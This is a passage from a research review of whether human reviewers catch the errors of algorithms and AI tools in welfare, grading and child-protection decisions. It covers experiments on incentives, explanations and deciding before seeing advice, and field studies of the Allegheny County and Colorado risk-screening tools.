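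Six people from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management judged the sets of questions, because there was no answer key to score them against. They compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated which they preferred.

| Drafts compared | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool v. adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
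| Adjudicator with tool v. tool alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool strongly preferred (p < 0.001) |
| Tool alone v. historical file | 90 | Tool preferred in 54%, file in 31% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone v. historical file | 105 | Adjudicator preferred in 56%, file in 26% (p = 0.001) |

Even without the tool, the adjudicators in the trial got better results than those in the agency's old files. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been better than average. They may have benefited from having no backlog and seeing the facts of each claim laid out neatly on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). Any of these would make a tool look good against old files even if it contributed nothing. If the agency had compared the tool only with its old files, the tool would have appeared to help,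 though on fairly weak statistical evidence.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time, but the measured saving was four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Editing took up the time they might have saved. The tool made the questionnaires slightly longer, with an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

Adjudicators improved the tool's drafts by editing them. They sent a draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time and almost never discarded one completely, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions to the raw ones. But the edited versions were no better than what adjudicators wrote from scratch, so the agency has no obvious reason to use the tool.

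The tool could help weaker staff. Two of the adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. The quality team rated their drafts well below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tool would probably help during a backlog, when agencies hire many inexperienced people. That is plausible, but the trial had no backlog and few if any beginners, and two people are too few to confirm it. The trial also measured the quality of the questions, so it can't establish whether the tool would reduce wrongful denials or wrongful awards.

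### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much simpler checking task. Each teacher saw one student's five-answer exercise, along with a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw a student with four correct answers, who deserved an 8, and others saw a student with one, who deserved a 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

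When the original grade was too harsh, the teachers' grades were still 1.38 points from the fair one, on average, if they thought that grade came from a colleague, and 1.58 points away if they thought it came from an algorithm. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent of the gap under the colleague label. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. Random assignment should make the adjustment almost unnecessary, so it seems safest to say that the algorithm label added between 0.2 and 0.3 points to the gap.

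When the grade was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points with a colleague and 1.81 with an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the effect of the label differed between harsh and lenient grades. If the same pattern held in a benefits office, reviewers would be slower to correct a wrongful denial by an algorithm than one by a colleague, but would treat wrongful awards from the two alike.

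The label is only a small part of the problem. Experienced teachers who could see the marked answers still left nearly half of a colleague's three-point error in place. The original grade seems to have acted as an anchor regardless of where it came from. Teachers also corrected less of the error when the grade was too generous, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a struggling student a 2.

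Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect on harsh grades to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both the harsh and the lenient case. If confidence in the grader made teachers leave a grade alone, they should have been more likely to keep the colleague's harsh grades than the algorithm's. The teachers also answered these questions after grading, so some may have chosen answers that justified what they had just done.

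The teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology appeared to defer most to the algorithm's harsh grades. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

The experiment also does not establish that people generally defer more to machines. Paoli's reviewers treated AI and human decisions alike, and the Dutch civil servants gave an algorithm's score less weight than a consultant's. The effect of an AI label seems to depend on the task, the kind of error and what people have recently heard about algorithms.

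### Who was better alone

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This average combines two opposite patterns, which may help explain why experiments like these reach different results.

| Who did better alone | Person with algorithm, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
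| The algorithm | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

When the algorithm did better than people working alone, people did 0.74 standard deviations better with it than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to rely on an algorithm, unlike people who do worse than the algorithm.

The Los Angeles experiment fits this pattern well. The caseworkers were less accurate than the chatbots, and the advice improved their accuracy but didn't bring it up to the chatbots' level. The Colorado experiment fits less well, because the adjudicators wrote better questions than the tool did and so should have improved further with its help, but they showed no detectable improvement. With only eight adjudicators, the result could easily differ from an average across so many varied experiments.

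In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output, as in human-in-the-loop review. Agencies have most reason to adopt an algorithm when it is more accurate than their staff, but that is also when adding a reviewer tends to lower accuracy. For decisions between fixed options, such as paying or refusing a claim, the average shortfall was 0.27. Vaccaro and colleagues don't conclude that agencies should remove people from such decisions. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Few experiments measure this benefit, because most score every error equally.

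*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the shortfall was disappearing. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues makes that less likely, because it found a shortfall of 0.35 in an almost entirely new set of studies. It again found that AI helped people most, compared with working alone, when the AI outperformed them. The update covers only generative AI and excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide to eligibility rules and fraud scores.

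The update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish a benefit. The update's result is a correlation across studies, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, agencies might do better to give caseworkers the parts of a claim that the algorithm handles badly than to have them approve or reject its conclusion.

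### What professional samples change

None of the three experiments compared professionals with lay people doing the same task, so they can't directly measure how much professional experience helps. The pooled evidence is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In 2026, they found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments with crowdworkers may therefore underestimate how much an algorithm would help a caseworker. But the other participants were not all professionals, and people who gain more over working alone don't necessarily catch more of the algorithm's errors.

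Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Whether the professional is better than the machine at the particular task seems to matter more. The Colorado adjudicators were doing their usual work, and they improved the tool's drafts. The Los Angeles caseworkers faced difficult questions about one of a dozen or more programmes they deal with, and they made many good suggestions worse. The personnel and banking staff in the European experiment did about as well as chance when choosing between strangers, so there was little professional skill for the algorithm to add to. To find out whether its reviewers will help, an agency should test them on its own claims, without the algorithm, rather than rely on their job titles.

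Experiments with professionals also give less precise results because their samples are smaller. Dores Cruz and colleagues had more than 1,600 participants in each of their experiments with the public, whereas the Colorado trial had eight adjudicators, whom managers had helped to choose. A trial that small can miss a modest benefit, and the people managers pick may be more careful than those who will eventually use the tool.

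The three experiments provide little evidence about favouritism. Gosciak and colleagues varied the age and sex of the clients in their questions, and neither made a significant difference to the caseworkers' accuracy. That is mildly reassuring, but the caseworkers only answered questions about the rules and did not approve or refuse claims. It is still unclear whether experienced caseworkers would make the partisan errors that appeared among the public, and finding out would require giving them claims from locals and immigrants to decide.

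## Tests of incentives, instructions, explanations and other remedies

An agency whose reviewers add as many errors as they remove can pay them for accuracy, explain the algorithm to them, or have them decide before they see the recommendation. A remedy might increase reviewers' effort, improve their ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, or make them more or less willing to override. In signal detection terms, a reviewer who only becomes more willing to override will accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones, and one who only becomes less willing will do the reverse.

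Most trials of these remedies recruited members of the public for tasks that had little to do with welfare. These trials are better evidence of the direction of a remedy's effect than of how large the effect would be on caseworkers.

### Paying for accuracy

Pay should mainly affect how much effort people make. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows why people may follow an AI too often even if they know exactly how accurate it is. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort that the person considers as bad as losing 1 penny. The effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone will therefore accept the answers of an AI that is right only 64 per cent of the time. A bonus of 1.25 pence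 for each correct answer reached independently would remove this distortion, because the person would earn it 80 per cent of the time, and the average of 1 penny per answer would offset the effort.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with an AI's help. One bonus applied to every photograph, and the other only to those where the AI had low confidence in its answer.

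| Payment for a correct answer | AI's answer accepted outright | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for working it out | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for working it out where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but some of this independence was only apparent, because participants could choose to work out the answer themselves, enter the one the AI had just given them, and collect the bonus. Those with the bonus on every photograph gave the AI's answer in this way 45 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those with no bonus.

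The targeted bonus seemed to help most on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent. The paper reports strong statistical evidence for the changes in accuracy, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment, because the overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, too small for an ordinary test with 60 people in each group to distinguish from chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. They classified about 15 photographs correctly in five minutes, compared with about 16 for people with no bonus, a difference that would matter to an office with a backlog.

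A bonus for accuracy alone can make people follow an algorithm more. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had almost 1,500 people estimate prices. Those whose pay depended on their performance spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than those on fixed pay. That is sensible if the algorithm is good, but an agency that pays for accurate decisions in the hope of catching more errors may instead get more agreement with the algorithm.

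### When correcting an error takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the experiment varied three things at random:

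- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- People who flagged an error either had to type in the correct figure or could simply move on.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate tenth.

Beck and colleagues then measured accuracy on the other seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong. The quality of the first three suggestions made no detectable difference. People who had just seen three wrong figures were about as likely to accept the next one as people who had seen three correct figures. The bonus made no detectable difference either, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best.

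People flagged fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure, apparently because of the extra work. They therefore missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues describe this as a loss of engagement, but accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68 per cent compared with 66. The difference disappeared after they adjusted for participants' characteristics. Most of the suggestions in this task were wrong, but with a mostly correct algorithm the extra work would probably raise accuracy.

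Requiring a written reason for each override adds a similar burden. This may reduce total errors if the algorithm is good, but it also makes reviewers less likely to correct the algorithm's errors. If most of those errors are wrongful denials, the harm falls mainly on eligible claimants. Requiring a reason for every decision, including agreement, would avoid pushing reviewers to accept the recommendation, but it would take longer.

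A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But they also rejected more correct suggestions, so their success isn't a good reason to recruit sceptics to check an algorithm that is usually right.

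The type of error mattered more than anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. On one table, only 21 per cent accepted a correct suggestion that took knowledge of how companies report emissions from purchased electricity to understand. Catching the mistake about Carol Dunne's arrears also requires knowledge of the rules. The figure on the screen matches the wage database, so only someone who knows the rule on back pay can see that it is wrong, and a bonus does not supply that knowledge.

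### Explaining how the algorithm works

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Mannheim, doubted in The Parliament Magazine that explanations help reviewers spot errors. He wrote that people in a new experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. In principle, explanations should help, at least if they reveal where the algorithm goes wrong.

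*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports mixed results from an experiment in which people viewed 16 images, each containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. Participants guessed the number of dots, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. The algorithm's estimates were too low because it counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled up, but the dots were denser in the middle. Of the 1,263 people in the main comparison, some received an explanation that showed them the patches, some were told the correct answer after each round, some got both, and some got neither.

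People who received the explanation moved away from the algorithm's estimates, but their own estimates were no closer to the truth and may have been further from it. Walter (2023) concludes in the policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right* that identifying a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. The distinction matters more for decisions about amounts, since a caseworker may realise that an algorithm awards too few hours of home care without knowing how many to award. When the decision is whether to pay or refuse a claim, rejecting a wrong refusal leaves only the right answer.

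Written reasons for advice can make people more willing to accept it, whether or not it is correct. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who read the AI's reasoning rejected less of its advice, both correct and incorrect. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and people working with it were right less often than that in most versions of the experiment.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that broke an AI's advice down into parts. The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode 39 per cent of its incorrect advice and 28 per cent of its correct advice. At that correction rate, they would have had to override less than about 13 per cent of the correct advice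 to remove more errors than they added.

These experiments may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of explanations that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. There were few studies, and they differed in many other ways, but reviewers may check explanations more carefully when the decision is part of their job.

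### Stating the algorithm's accuracy and warning about bias

Telling reviewers how accurate an algorithm is should change how readily they override it, but not make them better at finding particular mistakes. Reviewers do not always have this information. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia disagree in only 3.2 per cent of cases with a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Fewer than one in five of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, but the program does not display this figure.

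People often make little use of an accuracy figure. The Dutch participants who played school board members rarely followed a score described as 95 per cent accurate. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted reoffending, then learned a program's prediction and its 68 per cent accuracy rate, and seldom changed their minds. The Dutch experiments gave everyone the same figure, so they can't show whether people would have followed the score even less without it.

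The Italian and German professionals followed an algorithm as readily after a warning that it might lead them to discriminate as they followed a "fair" one, although such a warning should make reviewers more ready to override. The warning doesn't identify the cases in which the algorithm is biased, so a reviewer who takes it seriously still has to decide whether a particular refusal is discriminatory.

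### Giving reviewers the right answer

Feedback could help reviewers learn both where an algorithm fails and how good their own judgement is. In the dots experiment, people who learned the correct number after each round relied less on the algorithm and made better estimates. Those who received both feedback and the explanation did about as well as people who received neither, so the explanation seems to have cancelled the benefit of the feedback. Biermann and colleagues suspect that the explanation confused or annoyed some participants.

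Feedback may not have made people better judges of the algorithm. The correct answer from one round was also a good starting point for the next, since a person who knew that the last image held 2,000 dots could estimate whether the new one held more or fewer. The correct decision on one welfare claim is much less help with the next. A reviewer who learned that Dunne's claim should have succeeded would learn little about her neighbour's, unless the neighbour also has back pay.

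Another 302 participants provide better evidence that people can learn when to trust an algorithm. They received both the explanation and the feedback, but half of their images had evenly spread dots, on which the algorithm was accurate. They followed it more closely on those images. They could also see why it was accurate, because the patches it counted were typical of the whole image. An agency could do something similar by telling caseworkers that the program does not read scanned payslips and then showing them the cases where this caused a mistake. That would be more useful training than a general lecture on automation bias.

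Feedback is hard to give because agencies often learn the correct decision late or never. Walter recommends it mainly for stable settings, where the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same. An agency could give prompt feedback without waiting for appeals by mixing past claims into reviewers' caseloads, using claims whose correct outcome auditors have already established. Employers could use the same claims to reward careful checking, as Yin and colleagues propose.

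### Reading the case for both answers

People who know what the AI has concluded may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Reading the argument for the other answer should make the AI's mistakes easier to spot. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned a chatbot, and answered again. Half first read a language model's arguments for both answers. Each person had four questions, and the chatbot's answer was right for exactly three.

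Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they used the chatbot and 71 per cent afterwards, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying its answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

The arguments helped people on the questions the chatbot got wrong. However, people who read them moved less towards the chatbot's answers overall, and there was no clear evidence that they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The arguments may therefore have worked mostly by making people more sceptical. They also made people's final confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

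Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the chatbot was wrong, or about 38 per cent. Their overall accuracy implies that they also changed about 18 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, above the 12.5 per cent at which new errors would cancel out the corrections. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer when the participant asked it again, so these corrections required little human judgement. In another 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.

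Offering participants £6 for good questioning made no difference. But the condition for earning it was obscure, because an AI that imitated the participant's questions had to become at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Nobody earned the bonus, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary pay for accuracy.

In the second experiment, people searched online to check an AI's answers, some with guidance from the AI on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. A caseworker who looks up a rule could make the same mistake by searching only for the provision that the algorithm relied on. The published version of *Confirmation bias*, in the 2026 proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, limits its negative conclusions to the simple methods tested.

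### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who must decide before they see the algorithm's recommendation have to read the file, which should increase their effort and give them their own view to check the recommendation against. Agudo and colleagues tested this with Spanish speakers who judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the first experiment, 150 people considered three cases, and a fictitious AI was wrong about the last one. Half confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other half gave their judgement before seeing the assessment.

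| Correct in the case where the AI was wrong | Saw the AI's assessment first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the AI on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The people who judged first made much better judgements, but many abandoned them when they saw the wrong assessment. The remaining difference between the groups, 43 per cent compared with 34, could easily be due to chance.

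Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's wrong answer, while 32 ended with the right one and 32 with "medium". A decision to pay or refuse a claim has no middle option, so it is hard to know what these people would have done in a benefits office. If reviewers could respond to a disagreement by asking for more evidence, their doubt might be useful.

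The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer evidence of guilt or innocence. People who judged first again made better judgements before they saw the wrong advice. But after they saw it, only 31.3 per cent of them got all three affected cases right, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw the advice first. In the first experiment, people's own judgements had also been better after they had seen correct advice, which suggested a disadvantage to judging first. That difference did not appear in the second experiment.

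Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier ingredients for a meal did better when the advice was wrong if they had answered before seeing it. The order probably matters, but answering first doesn't reliably prevent errors in the final decision.

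Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else. This would at least preserve the person's first judgement, which was the more accurate one when the AI was wrong. But their experiments did not include anyone to settle disagreements, and an agency would need enough staff to do this.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (ICML 2026) studied the review of welfare eligibility decisions, but used language models as the reviewers. Four models made 16,070 decisions. When they saw the recommendation before forming a provisional view, they corrected fewer errors in routine cases, by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers present this as a source of hypotheses, not as an estimate of human behaviour. One hypothesis is that reviewers rely on an algorithm more in unusual claims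 as it becomes more accurate on routine ones, but only if they see its advice first. An experiment with caseworkers could test this using claims that involve missing documents or gig-work income.

### Making reviewers answerable

Reviewers who know in advance that they will have to justify their decisions have a reason to try harder. They may also become more or less willing to override the algorithm, depending on what they expect to have to explain. A caseworker has a reason to agree with the algorithm if their supervisor asks only about overrides, and a reason to disagree if they want to seem knowledgeable.

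*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment that gave some participants a reason to care about how they appeared, although their image had no effect on their pay. These participants followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, even though they knew the recommendations were 85 per cent accurate. Their accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 per cent. The answers they substituted for the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time.

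In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a repeat of their Dutch school board experiment, designed to test more directly whether accountability reduces selective adherence. A randomly chosen group would be made accountable before deciding. The conference abstract gives no results.

A clear test of whether accountability reduces this bias would require a much larger experiment than the original. Among citizens, the Moroccan surname raised the dismissal rate by only 3.7 percentage points. Even if accountability removed that gap entirely, researchers would need roughly 8,000 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, whereas the original experiment with surnames had 904. A task that produces more bias to begin with would be a better test.

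### Welfare decisions and the algorithm alone

Of these remedies, only paying for accuracy and giving clearer instructions have been tested on people deciding welfare cases. In *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, they lowered reviewers' error rates, but the rates were still higher than the algorithms'. The ICML simulation used welfare cases but no human reviewers, and the other experiments used different tasks.

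Some of those experiments allow a comparison with the algorithm alone.

| What the researchers changed | Algorithm alone | People with the algorithm, before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required people to type in the correct figure (Beck and colleagues) | 43% | 66% | 68% |
| Showed arguments for both answers (*Confirmation bias*) | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Gave people a reason to care about their image (*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*) | 85% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

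Only Beck and colleagues' participants beat the algorithm, and they did so with or without the extra work. In the study's accuracy figures, an error counts as caught if a participant flagged it, even if they then entered another wrong figure. The algorithm was also unusually easy to beat, because four of its seven suggestions were wrong. If those four included one of each type of error, participants caught about two-thirds of the errors and rejected about a third of the correct suggestions, mostly because of the confusing table on purchased electricity. At those rates, they would reduce errors only if the algorithm was wrong more than a third of the time.

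Feedback on the dots task had a more striking effect. The algorithm's estimates were better on average than the participants' in 14 of the 16 rounds without feedback, but the participants' estimates were better in 14 of the 16 when they received it. But this algorithm made the same kind of mistake in every round, and participants learned the right answer within moments of guessing.

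## Field studies in child protection and the courts

When a teacher, doctor or neighbour in the United States reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator to the family. They can't investigate every report, and a wrong decision can put a family through a frightening, intrusive investigation or leave a child in danger. Some counties give these workers a risk score that an algorithm calculates from the family's records. Studies of how workers use the score provide the strongest evidence that reviewers can correct an algorithm's errors. Judges also see risk scores when they set bail or pass sentence, but their overrides have a much poorer record.

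### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker screening the report sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

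For the first two and a half years, the tool often showed the wrong number. Some of its database queries returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could open the records themselves.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated families with an understated score later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

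Workers also overrode the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. They investigated only 66 per cent of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

That last comparison is weak. The fuller 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* counts only 41 reports with a mistaken mark. With so few, a rate of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance. The 2022 version also compares these reports with similar ones that had no mark, and finds that the mistaken mark made an investigation more likely, though this result is uncertain too. Both findings can be true, since workers may have been more sceptical of a mistaken mark than of a correct one and still have followed it too often.

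The evidence on understated scores is much stronger because there were so many of them. In the 10,946 reports the researchers analysed, the displayed score was too low in 53 per cent, too high in 24 per cent and correct in 22 per cent, though most discrepancies were small. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a mandatory mark, 1,958 had none. Workers investigated the unmarked reports at about the same rate as those with a mark.

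### What the fault can and can't prove

A worker who ignored the tool completely would also have investigated more of the families with understated scores, just from reading their files. The pattern therefore rules out blind obedience to the tool, but it doesn't show that any worker considered the score and judged it wrong.

There is separate evidence that workers used the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 65 per cent of the cases that would have merited a mandatory mark and 61 per cent of the others. Afterwards, they investigated 77 and 49 per cent. No similar change occurred between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a general trend is unlikely to explain it. But most cases that merited a mark didn't display one, which makes it less clear how the tool caused the change. The researchers suggest that these cases usually still displayed fairly high scores, and that having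 the tool may have drawn workers' attention to family history in general.

The fault also depended partly on the features of the case, so families with understated scores may have differed from other families in ways that even the corrected score doesn't capture. And the researchers had to recalculate the correct scores later, after some records had changed. For example, the person named as the likely abuser might not be the one named at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the zeros.

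Another limit is that "wrong" here means different from what the tool should have displayed. The tool can be wrong about a family even when it works perfectly, and the fault doesn't test whether workers catch those mistakes. The errors it caused were also unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was a few clicks away. In Carol Dunne's case, the equivalent would be a wage database that showed her earnings as zero while her payslips lay open on the desk.

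The workers corrected many individual errors without discovering the fault that caused them. A county that tracked overrides might have discovered the fault sooner by asking why staff kept investigating low-scoring families with extensive records.

### Senior and junior workers

De-Arteaga and her colleagues wondered whether the workers did well because many of them had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, the benefit would fade as those workers left. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) examined this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, with 16 junior workers who had never done the job without it. Another 49 people worked on a temporary basis.

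Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers did. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the scale raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points with a junior worker and 0.8 with a senior one. Senior workers investigated more families overall, and at an average score their investigation rate was about 6 percentage points higher. Supervisors sometimes gave senior workers the more complex cases, which may explain part of this difference.

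But juniors compensated for the fault just as well as seniors. When the tool understated the risk and no mandatory mark appeared, seniors were 14 points more likely to investigate than when the same score was correct, and juniors 15 points. This is encouraging for agencies with high staff turnover, although these juniors worked alongside people who remembered the old way of working, and the result might differ in an office where nobody does.

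Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Across all staff, an understated score raised the chance of an investigation by 12 percentage points compared with a correct one, but an overstated score lowered it by only 4. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that workers would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger, and that overstated scores may be harder to spot. Benefits staff who similarly feared wrongful awards might catch claims whose fraud scores were too low but leave honest claimants with inflated scores under suspicion.

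### Gaps by race and neighbourhood

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also examines who would have been investigated if the tool had made the decisions. The researchers compared the reports that workers investigated with an equal number of the highest-scoring reports.

| Share of reports investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
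| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 points, compared with 9 for the workers who used it. The gap between neighbourhoods would have been 11 points with the tool alone, compared with 1 for the workers. Workers narrowed both gaps by giving weight to things besides the score, such as what the caller had said, which differed less between the groups than the score did. They did not override the score more readily for some groups than for others.

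A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean fewer mistakes, since the groups may differ in how many children are in danger. The racial gap in the workers' own decisions was also 9 points before the tool was in use, so the tool didn't change it. Cheng and Chouldechova found that race no longer predicted the decision once they accounted for the details of each report. They caution that race can still affect decisions through those details, because older records may reflect past prejudice.

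### A randomised trial in Colorado

A study of one county before and after a change can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomised whole households. For half of them, workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care within two years, and for the rest, workers saw no score.

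Teams of about five people made the decisions. They listened to the full account of the allegation, looked up the score if there was one, and talked until they all agreed. They didn't have to use the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available. The tool used extensive information about the family's past but didn't take the new allegation into account. The workers knew this, and their training included examples of high scores that didn't call for an investigation.

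Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report, to find out what happened to the children. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, including visits for injuries and exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
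| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The 21 per cent fall in injuries is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The index just meets that standard. The researchers chose its six components in advance but not the method of combining them, though several other methods gave similar results. The fall in the worst 1 per cent has the lowest p-value, but it amounts to about 20 children, and the researchers had not registered that test in advance. All six components moved in the right direction, which makes a chance result less likely. Overall, this is good evidence that the tool helped, but rather weaker evidence of how much.

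The teams achieved this without investigating more families, as the rate stayed at around 30 per cent. They also didn't become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Instead, they chose different children at each level of the score. The researchers had assigned households at random, so the two groups of children faced the same dangers to begin with. With the tool, the children whom the teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations. The teams had apparently become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also recorded injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent.

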